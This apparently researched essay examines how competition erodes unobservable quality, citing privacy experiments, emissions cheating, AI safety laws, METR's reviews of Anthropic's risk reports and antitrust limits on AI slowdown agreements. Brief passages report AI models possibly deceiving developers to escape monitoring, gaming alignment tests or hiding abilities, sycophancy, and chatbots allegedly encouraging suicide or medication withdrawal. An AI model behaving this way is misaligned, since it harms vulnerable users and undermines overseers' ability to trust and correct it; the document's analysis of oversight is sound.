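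Customers can act on such grades more easily than on a resignation. But the panel relies mostly on public documents and companies' survey answers, so a developer could improve its grade by publishing better policies without following them more carefully. The index may still help if it leads companies to publish promises that employees and journalists can check. It does little to distinguish Anthropic from OpenAI, which had the same grade.

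Reviewers with access to a company's confidential evidence can find out more. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

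The public learned about this weakness only because Anthropic let METR see the evidence. Anthropic deserves some credit for that, but a developer that refuses such a review avoids the criticism, and customers may wrongly conclude that it has fewer problems. Reviewers who need a company's permission to return also have a reason to be gentle, much as credit-rating agencies have a reason to please the companies that pay them. METR's blunt report suggests that this pressure didn't decide the outcome here.

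## Whether consumers pay for privacy and other goods they cannot observe

Even if parents trust the tutoring company to keep spending £4 a lesson on teacher training, the company can afford it only if enough parents will pay the extra. Researchers have studied this kind of choice most closely for privacy. People say they value privacy but can rarely observe it, since a shopper doesn't see what a website does with their details after a sale.

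The privacy paradox is the gap between how much people say they care about privacy and how little they do to protect it. *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (Solove, 2021) reviews many examples, including a 2005 study of people who were highly concerned about companies collecting details such as their name and address. Of these people, 87.5% had still used their real details to get a loyalty card.

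### Experiments with real purchases and data

Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch (2010), in *Unwillingness to pay for privacy*, let 225 students in Berlin buy a DVD from either of two online shops. Both shops asked for the buyer's name, postal address and email address. One also asked for monthly income and date of birth, and the other for favourite colour and year of birth. When the shop that asked about income was €1 cheaper, 39 of 42 buyers chose it. When prices were equal, 15 chose it and 17 chose the other shop, although 95% of the students had said they were interested in protecting their personal information.

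The result at equal prices is more surprising, because privacy cost those buyers nothing. Eight of the 15 who gave their income said they were less willing to reveal it than their favourite colour. But only 32 people bought a DVD at equal prices, so the 95% confidence interval for the share who prefer the more private shop is about 36% to 69%.

In *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017) asked MIT students for their closest friends' email addresses and offered a random half of them pizza in return. Among students who weren't offered pizza, 5.3% protected their friends by giving only invalid addresses, compared with 2.5% of those who were. Students who had expressed more concern about privacy responded to the offer much like everyone else.

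Even without the offer of pizza, about 95% of students in this experiment didn't protect their friends' privacy in this way, so the offer changed the behaviour of only about 3 in 100. Yet people often cite the experiment to show that students will give up their friends' privacy for pizza.

The same students also chose a digital wallet, an app for holding bitcoin. The wallet that best hid their transactions from the public was chosen by 78% of students when it was first on the list and 65% when it wasn't. Athey and colleagues showed some students a reassuring text about email encryption, which had no bearing on the wallets. Those students were less likely to avoid government surveillance (85% against 88%), though chance could explain that difference.

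How much people seem to value privacy also depends on whether they already have it. In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) offered gift cards to 349 women at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. One card was anonymous and held $10. The other held $12, but the researchers could link its purchases to the shopper's name. Among women who first received the anonymous card, 52% kept it when offered a swap. Among those who first received the $12 card, only 10% swapped it for the anonymous one.

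People usually want more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, and the gap is especially large for privacy. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, puts the ratio in the gift-card study at 5.47, compared with a typical 2.92 for other goods. This makes it harder for a company to win customers by offering privacy in a market where every rival tracks people. Its potential customers start without privacy, like the women who started with the $12 card, nine in ten of whom kept the extra money.

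Shoppers in one experiment paid more for privacy when they could compare it as easily as price. Tsai, Egelman and colleagues (2007), in *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior*, gave people $45 to buy batteries and a sex toy online with their own credit cards, and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. Everyone used a search engine that listed each shop's price. For one group, it also rated each shop's privacy policy with up to four green boxes. The items cost about $15 each, and this group paid an average of 59 cents more for the batteries and 62 cents more for the sex toy than people who saw no ratings.

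Another group saw the same boxes but believed they rated each site's accessibility to people with poor sight. This group paid almost no more than people who saw no boxes, so the boxes alone didn't lead people to pay more. INFORMS's *Online Consumers Willing to Pay Premium for Net Privacy* (2011) reports, from the published version, that 47.4% of people who could see the privacy ratings bought their batteries from the shop with the best rating, compared with 5.6% of those who saw no ratings.

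Tsai and colleagues screened out people who saw little privacy risk in online shopping, so the general public might pay less. But the more private shops charged only a little extra, so some participants might have been willing to pay more. The ratings were based on the shops' own descriptions of their policies, and nobody checked whether the shops followed them, so a shop that broke its own policy could have earned the same 59 cents.

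### Why behaviour and stated concern differ

The simplest explanation is that people don't care much about privacy and exaggerate their concern in surveys. This fits the DVD buyers who disclosed their income to save €1, but it fits the gift card results less well, because women randomly assigned to start with one card or the other should have valued privacy about equally.

Consumers' ignorance explains more of the evidence. Shoppers who can't tell which site protects their data have no reason to pay one of them extra, and when Tsai and colleagues told shoppers which sites did, some paid more. People may also be unsure what harm a disclosure could do. Cofone tested this by offering 357 Americans a $7 Starbucks voucher if a website could publish their name and favourite drink, or a $5 voucher if it couldn't. They could choose immediately or wait a week for more information about the website.

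People who expect to give in to temptation should be willing to pay to choose early, while people unsure of the risk should be willing to pay to wait. The share who waited fell from 22% to 14% when waiting cost $1, and the share who chose the private voucher early fell further, from 25% to 10%, when choosing early cost $1. Cofone concludes that uncertainty affects these decisions more than temptation does, but the evidence is weak because only 17 people paid to wait and 12 paid to choose privacy early. In the group that had to pay to wait, 65% took the $7 voucher straight away, which suggests that many didn't mind strangers knowing what they drink.

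People who have given up on protecting their privacy may also look indifferent to it. To manage their own privacy, they would have to work out how thousands of organisations might combine their data over many years. Solove thinks this task is impossible and that giving up is a rational response. If he's right, longer privacy policies and more settings won't do much to help even people who care a great deal about privacy.

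Solove mainly argues that there is no paradox, because people in surveys answer about privacy in general, whereas people in experiments decide about one risk in one situation. A woman might sell her address to a shop for a dollar if she expects only catalogues to result, but she wouldn't sell it to a stalker at that price. The Berlin students showed only that they wouldn't pay €1 to hide their income from one shop, in a country where the law limited what the shop could do with it. People can also value a right to privacy for everyone while choosing not to use it themselves.

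This is a good argument against inferring that privacy is worth little from how cheaply people sell their data. But it doesn't help a company that protects privacy, which earns money only from what people do in particular situations. The Berlin students may have valued privacy in general, but they made only 3 of their 42 purchases from the more private shop when it charged €1 more.

### Apple's tracking prompt

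In 2021, Apple began requiring other companies' apps on its phones to ask users for permission before tracking them. Research reported by 9to5Mac found that the share of US Apple users whom advertisers could track fell from 73% to 18%. But eMarketer's *Advertising is still recovering after a year of AppTrackingTransparency* reports that more people agreed to tracking than the most pessimistic forecasts had predicted.

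Apple's prompt turned something most people never saw into a yes-or-no question. People now kept their privacy unless they agreed to give it up, like the women who started with the anonymous gift card. The prompt therefore shows that many people will choose privacy when the choice is easy and free, but not that they would pay for it.

The prompt badly hurt companies that relied on tracking. *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, by Guy Aridor and colleagues, found that click-through rates fell by 37% for the Meta advertisements most affected by the prompt. Advertisers moved some of their spending to Google, but firms that had depended heavily on Meta still lost substantial revenue compared with less dependent firms. Small online shops suffered especially, according to UCLA Anderson Review. eMarketer estimated the combined cost to Twitter, Snap, Meta and YouTube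 at $16 billion.

An app maker that introduced such a prompt alone would probably have lost advertising revenue to rivals that didn't. Apple could impose it on every app maker at once because it controls the phones' software. Apple may also have gained from the change, which gave it a potentially large advantage in its own advertising business, according to Digiday's *Two years into Apple’s ATT, ad-tech still sees growth despite slowdowns*.

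Users may have gained less privacy than the fall in the "trackable" share from 73% to 18% suggests. 9to5Mac reports that advertisers found other, less effective ways to follow people without the identifier that Apple had restricted. The trackable share is itself a metric, and it doesn't count tracking by these other methods.

### Leaving ChatGPT over military work

A dispute in early 2026 gave AI users a reason to switch providers over values. On 27 February, Anthropic lost a contract with the Pentagon after refusing to let its AI be used for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours later.

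Some users reacted immediately. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) cites figures from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use. US deletions of ChatGPT's app rose by 295% on 28 February from the day before. Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on the 27th and 51% on the 28th. Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the country, and one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775% in a day, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

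These percentages make the number of people who left sound larger than it was. If one user in 10,000 had deleted ChatGPT on the Friday, a 295% rise would mean about four in 10,000 deleted it on the Saturday. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash* reports that ChatGPT still had 250.5 million daily mobile users worldwide after the backlash.

The daily figures also can't show whether people kept using Claude, or whether they used it alongside ChatGPT. Downloading it was free, so the figures don't show that anyone would pay more for a product from a developer whose values they preferred. App downloads reveal even less about companies that buy AI for their staff.

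It isn't clear what difference users thought they were choosing, either. According to Axios, the Pentagon had agreed to limits for OpenAI similar to those Anthropic wanted. Some people may have objected to OpenAI taking a rival's place, or doubted that the Pentagon would keep to the limits. Others may have reacted to the public quarrel without knowing how similar the terms were.

Customers can also punish a developer for its restraint, so stronger customer demand doesn't always favour the more careful company. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic as a supplier because Anthropic insisted on limits. ChatGPT users who wanted the flattering GPT-4o back were protesting against a safer model.

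### What demand can do, and what it needs first

Without outside help, demand may support only a small market for privacy. Solove describes a survey by Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler about Gmail, Google's free email service, which at the time scanned the content of messages. Respondents rated this scanning 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness on average, but only about 35% would pay for email without it. Half of those would pay at least $15 a year, and 3% of all respondents would pay more than $120.

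If people acted as they said they would in the survey, a provider charging $15 a year would sign up about 17 of every 100 users and earn roughly $260 a year. At $120, it would sign up only three but earn $360. It would therefore earn more by selling privacy to three users at the higher price, leaving the other 97 without it.

Reaching more people requires a comparison that buyers can see when they choose, as in the experiment by Tsai and colleagues, and someone to check that it's true. If a tutoring company printed its own curiosity rating beside its fee, a rival that had stopped training its teachers could print one too. Where people are unlikely to study any rating, giving them the protection by default may work better, as it did on Apple's phones. A single company can do this for its own customers, but if the protection costs money, it still has to ask them to pay the extra £4.

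Informing consumers does less to get them to pay for goods that mainly benefit other people. Suppose a safer AI model costs £5 a month more, and each subscription to it prevents £50 a month in expected harm, spread evenly over eight billion people. The customer's share of that benefit is far less than a penny. Even a customer who knew this would pay the extra £5 only out of concern for others. Some people who deleted ChatGPT over military work probably acted out of such concern, but switching to Claude cost them almost nothing.

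## Regulation and liability as ways to make unmeasured quality count

A law can require every tutoring company to train its teachers to keep children curious, so that no company loses families to a rival that skips the training. Suppose a law makes each firm in the earlier two-firm market put at least 2 of its 10 units of effort into unmeasured work. A firm that made this change alone would keep only 36% of the market if parents were very sensitive to perceived quality (k = 5). If both must make it, each keeps 50%, and every child gets tutoring with a true value of 4.24 instead of 3.72.

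The law also reduces the market share a firm loses by exceeding the minimum. A firm that moved alone to 3 units would keep 24% of the market without the law but 36% with it, because the law makes its rival less attractive to parents too.

Each firm can still gain by secretly breaking the law. Returning to the old split would win it 64% of the market, which is worth an extra £2.8 million a year if the two firms otherwise share £20 million in revenue equally. If inspectors have a one-in-ten chance of catching it each year, the fine must be about £28 million to cancel the gain. The inspectors must also be able to tell how much a firm does for children's curiosity, which parents never could.

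### What each tool has to measure

Lawmakers have four main tools, and each depends on someone being able to measure something different:

| Tool | Example for tutoring | What someone has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Performance standard | Pupils must reach a set level on a test of curiosity | The result itself |
| Required procedure | Teachers must complete 20 hours of training | Whether the company followed the steps |
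| Disclosure | Companies must publish their training hours | Whether the published information is true |
| Liability | Families can sue a company that harms their child | The harm and its cause, after the event |

A performance standard lets companies find the cheapest way to reach a result, but it works only as well as the test used to measure that result. Inspectors can more easily check whether a required procedure was followed, but following it doesn't guarantee quality. Requiring teachers to be trained, for example, doesn't ensure that they interest their pupils. Disclosure helps only if buyers understand the information and care about it.

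Liability needs no metric in advance, so a court can consider a harm that no regulator thought of. But the victim has to prove what caused the harm, and the company has to be able to pay. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, used limits like these to explain why societies often regulate dangerous activities as well. A company that cares only about money will buy a safeguard if

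c ≤ p × q × (the smaller of H and A)

Here c is the cost of the safeguard, p is the amount by which it lowers the chance of harm, and q is the chance that victims would win in court. H is the size of the harm, and A is the most the company can pay.

Suppose a safeguard lowers the chance of a £100 billion disaster by one percentage point, so it is worth up to £1 billion to society. If the company has £10 billion and victims would win in court half the time, the company will spend at most £50 million on the safeguard.

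### Cheating on the test and choosing the tester

Volkswagen sold diesel cars that met the American limit on nitrogen oxides only during laboratory tests. Software detected the tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the emission controls down on ordinary roads. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess emissions in 2014 by measuring them on the road with portable equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

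Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid $4.3 billion in US penalties, on top of a settlement of up to $14.7 billion. The European Union (EU) began testing new models on the road that year. One carmaker could hardly have afforded this kind of continual correction alone, but the new test put no carmaker at a disadvantage because all of them had to pass it.

Governments often leave testing to private firms, which may compete for the customers whose products they test. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more rivals nearby passed considerably more of the cars they tested, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed.

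New York limited what garages could charge for emissions tests, so they had little room to compete on price. Fixed prices seem to have helped English hospitals compete on quality after 2006, but patients want good care, whereas many drivers want to pass the test even if their cars pollute too much. Competition gave customers more of what they wanted in both markets, and in New York that harmed everyone who breathed the air.

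Becker and Milbourn found that the older credit rating agencies gave higher and less accurate ratings where their new rival Fitch grew. Financial regulators had written such ratings into their rules, for example to limit which bonds some funds could hold, so a more generous rating also loosened the rule. In 2010, Congress told federal agencies to stop relying on ratings in this way.

Changing who chooses and pays the tester can solve much of this problem. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally hired its own pollution auditor. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard,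 and the factories in this group then polluted less.

### Why flying became safer despite competition on fares

Flying has become much safer even though passengers can't see how well an airline maintains its engines and US airlines have been free to compete on fares since 1978. *Airline safety* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) estimates that the worldwide risk of death each time a passenger boards a flight fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22.

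Better engines and navigation explain some of this, but the rules had several advantages that rules for tutoring would lack. Every airline must meet the same maintenance and training standards, so none can lower its fares by openly skipping them. A crash is almost impossible to hide, and in the United States a board that doesn't set the rules investigates it and publishes the cause. Since 1976, American pilots have also been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. Regulators can therefore learn about a danger before it kills anyone.

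The rules don't remove the pressure completely. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones had more accidents, especially if they were small. When Boeing was hurrying to match a new Airbus, the US regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

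### What the AI laws require

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's very similar Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. Both laws place their strictest duties on companies that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious safety incidents to the state (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025; New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

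The EU's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce their risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice gives the details.

| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
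| Duties apply from | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Harm that counts | Includes death or serious harm to one person, and violations of fundamental rights | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Same as California |
| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
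| Outside evaluation | The code requires it, with exceptions | Optional | Optional |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Both American laws combine disclosure with procedures that companies write for themselves, but neither sets a level of safety that a model must reach. New York can fine a company that breaks its own framework, so a company that promises less has fewer commitments it can be fined for breaking. A company can also weaken a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

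SB 53's duties still have some value against competitive pressure. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that much of the law requires what major companies already claimed to do, which holds large competitors to the same rules. A large rival can no longer save money by publishing nothing, or lie about following its framework without legal risk. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency should come first because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason not to write a specific test into law too early, but it leaves open when lawmakers should go further.

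Both states also require companies to report some near misses. A company must report that a model deceived it to escape monitoring, even if nobody was hurt, when the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. These reports could help regulators much as pilots' reports to NASA do. Customers will learn less, because both states exempt the reports from public-records laws and will publish only anonymised summaries, which buyers can't use to choose the more careful developer.

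Enforcement is only beginning. New York's AI office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). The fines are small for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

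The EU can impose much larger fines, but it has postponed many of its rules, partly to keep European companies competitive. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives the new dates for high-risk uses: December 2027 for most, and August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover. The bodies writing the technical standards for these uses missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on how companies manage quality. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic and thinks they have only given the EU more time.

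So far, the American laws mainly produce documents, though false ones can now lead to a fine. The EU's rules cover more of the harm that no benchmark measures. They already ban some manipulative AI that causes significant harm, but regulators still have to prove both the manipulation and the harm.

### Testing outside evaluation on Anthropic

Outside evaluators could check whether the documents are sound. CSIS reports that, before passing their laws, lawmakers in California and New York removed a requirement to use outside evaluators, in New York after fierce opposition. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that Illinois kept this requirement in SB 315, which takes effect in 2027.

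METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report gives some idea of what an evaluator can achieve. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) called the evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk was probably low. The terms favoured Anthropic because, according to the review, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and Anthropic could veto or redact the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

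In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. By November, METR had much fuller access to Anthropic's private data and could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything important. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

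These reviews show that a company's chosen evaluator can disagree with it in public. But METR could not measure the risk the way the West Virginia researchers measured exhaust gas. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) depends on a series of judgements, including that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Training may simply have taught models to do well on alignment tests. Cotra therefore thinks it is too early to rely on auditors to verify companies' claims, and wants the evidence itself to be public.

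If laws require outside evaluation but let developers pick the evaluator, some developers may look for a lenient one, as New York's drivers did. Regulators could assign evaluators and pay them from a common fund, as in Gujarat. RAISE already charges large developers for the cost of running New York's AI office, so the state has a way to collect the money.

### Where the chatbot lawsuits stand

RAISE creates no new right to sue, but it doesn't limit existing ones. When a chatbot harms people one at a time, their families can still sue under ordinary law.

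The cases against Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, have gone furthest. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with most of her claims over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle that case and several others. A settlement can compensate a family without establishing whether the chatbot caused the death.

OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits by November 2025. In June 2026, a Canadian mother sued the company and Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

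Later that month, Bowen Wan's parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped their daughter stop the medicine that controlled her epileptic seizures. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their claim that the chatbot was in effect practising medicine without a licence. No court has yet tested whether stopping the medicine contributed to her death, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026).

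Proving that a chatbot caused the harm will be the hardest part of a lawsuit for many families. Saved conversations can show what the chatbot wrote, which is better evidence than most people harmed by a product have. But many people who confide in a chatbot are already ill or in distress, and a jury has to decide what would have happened without it.

The threat of liability may already be changing products. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT a week after the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued it in August 2025, though it may have been planning them anyway. Lawsuits put much less pressure on a company over small harms spread across millions of users. If a chatbot's flattery leads someone to make slightly worse decisions, they may never notice, and would have little reason to sue over any one decision.

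## Antitrust limits on agreements to protect quality or safety

Without waiting for a law, the two tutoring firms could agree to split their effort evenly between test scores and curiosity. Children would get better tutoring, and neither firm would lose customers. But with less competition, the firms might also work less. If they cut their total effort by more than about 31%, from 10 units to below 6.9, children would be worse off than before the agreement. The firms could also use their meetings to raise fees together.

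Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, limits what rivals may agree to do. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. As Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se and won't consider any justification. Companies that lose such a case can owe their customers three times the harm they caused.

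### The engineers who refused to bid

The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics stopped members from competing on price. It barred them from discussing fees until a client had provisionally chosen an engineer. When the Justice Department sued, the Society argued that clients who picked the cheapest engineer would get careless and dangerous designs. Its defense resembles the argument that competition erodes unmeasured goods, since few clients can tell how carefully an engineer checked a design.

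In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the defence that a ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court held that Congress had already decided that competition serves the public and that judges could not make exceptions for potentially dangerous products, so it didn't rule on whether bidding made buildings less safe. It left room for ethical rules that help competition work, and governments could still require safe designs through building codes.

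### Cooperation that held quality down

American carmakers began sharing patents and research on smog control in the 1950s. Cooperation seemed sensible because few drivers would pay extra for cleaner exhaust that mostly benefited other people. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had also agreed not to install pollution controls ahead of one another. The carmakers had told California that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before their 1967 models, but after the state approved four devices from outside suppliers in 1964, they fitted controls to their 1966 models. They settled the case in 1969 through a court-approved agreement called a consent decree, without admitting wrongdoing, so the allegations never went to trial.

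The European Commission had stronger evidence in 2021, when it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million. Between 2009 and 2014, they and Daimler had agreed on the size of the tanks for AdBlue, a fluid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust, and on roughly how much of it their cars would use. All three had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, and the Commission found that they had avoided competing to do so. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the cartel. The case was separate from Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. The Commission also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, including a standard filler neck for the tanks.

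In both cases, the authorities objected to agreements that discouraged any firm from doing better than the rest. An agreement on a minimum standard leaves firms free to exceed it, but it can shut out a rival. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential American safety code. They said that plastic was dangerous in a fire, and they recruited 230 people to join the association that published the code and vote against plastic, which lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988, the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel makers, Allied Tube.

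### Washing machines and chickens

Antitrust authorities have allowed some agreements. In 2000, the European Commission let nearly all of Europe's washing-machine makers agree to stop selling their least efficient models, so no manufacturer had to worry that a rival would keep selling the cheap ones. The Commission estimated that buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months, and that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost.

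Dutch supermarkets, poultry farmers and meat processors had less success with the "Chicken of Tomorrow". They agreed that by 2020 supermarkets would sell only chicken raised to somewhat better standards, with slower growth and more space. In 2015, the Dutch competition authority estimated from a survey that shoppers would pay an extra 82 cents a kilo for this (68 cents for animal welfare and 14 cents for the environment). The improvements would cost €1.46 a kilo. The authority objected because shoppers would lose 64 cents a kilo on average and could no longer choose the cheaper chicken.

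This calculation counts a chicken's suffering only to the extent that shoppers would pay to prevent it. It also relies on what people say they would pay, which can differ from what they do, as the research on privacy found. But later events partly supported the authority. When it looked again in 2020, supermarkets had separately introduced chicken raised to higher welfare standards than those in the abandoned agreement. Campaigners had pressed the supermarkets, and shoppers could compare welfare labels. A good that nobody can put on a label might not have improved in the same way.

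In 2023, the EU and the UK explained how companies could lawfully make agreements on sustainability. The EU's guidelines protect a common standard if, among other conditions, joining is voluntary, members may exceed the standard, and either prices don't rise significantly or the members have no more than 20% of the market. Other agreements can be lawful if they compensate the buyers they harm, but wider benefits count only as far as those buyers share in them. The UK is more generous towards agreements that fight climate change, because its regulator counts the benefits to everyone in the country, whether or not they buy the product.

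Extending the British approach to AI might still not be enough. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a safer model costs £5 more a month and each subscription prevents £50 in harm, spread evenly over the world's population. Britain has less than 1% of that population. If an agreement covered only British subscriptions, the regulator would count only the benefit to people in Britain, about 43p for each £5 of added cost. A worldwide agreement could pass, since people in Britain would also gain from safer subscriptions elsewhere.

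### Which AI agreements carry the most risk

*AI & Antitrust* (2021), by Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, was an early study of how competition law might affect cooperation on AI safety. It focused on EU law, found possible conflicts with several proposals for cooperation, and suggested ways to reduce them. One of these proposals was OpenAI's promise to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that came close to building very powerful AI before OpenAI did.

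The cases above and Felstead's analysis suggest this rough ranking under American law:

| Agreement | Legal risk | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety research | Low | Sharing product plans at the same time |
| Common test standards | Low if open and voluntary | Designing a test to exclude a rival |
| Sharing information on incidents | Low to moderate | Revealing prices, customers or launch dates |
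| Joint conditions for releasing a model | High | Requiring companies to wait for one another |
| A coordinated pause | Highest | Binding commitments to stop development |

The Frontier Model Forum works on the first three. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. It publishes guidance on testing for severe risks and helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. In 2025, its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. This work can lower the cost of safety precautions for each company, but it doesn't commit any of them to delay a model.

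Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed such a commitment in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models. Everyone would resume once they had dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. If each decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to challenge. If they sign a contract with one another, a court could treat it as a limit on output and condemn it without considering safety. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. Companies are more likely to keep to a pause that includes notification, verification and penalties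 for leaving, but a plaintiff would use these same terms to prove that an agreement exists.

### The slowdown lawsuit

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Amodei thought the government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the proposals the same day, though Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption.

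Six days later, four subscribers sued, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, making subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint rests almost entirely on public statements. The subscribers treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, and they cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and under the 1978 engineers' decision they may not need to.

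Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the subscribers accept each company's right to slow down alone, which companies say they can't do for long. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior staff at several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The staff wanted to show why an agreement was necessary, but the complaint uses their statement as evidence that one existed.

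### Guidance and a proposed exemption

American companies have little official advice on such agreements. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, notes that the government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors in the last weeks of the previous administration and didn't replace them. The Justice Department and the FTC are working on new ones, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

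In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Schnabel and Crane, in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), support the bill as a way to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation. Schiff's office, in *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), points out that companies may already share information about cyber threats but have no equivalent protection for sharing information about AI threats.

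The bill would let companies share information and assistance to reduce severe risks, including weapons development, theft by hostile states and loss of human control. They could also agree to delay training or releasing models if they first told the Justice Department which risk they were addressing and how far the restriction would go. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the overall risk, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

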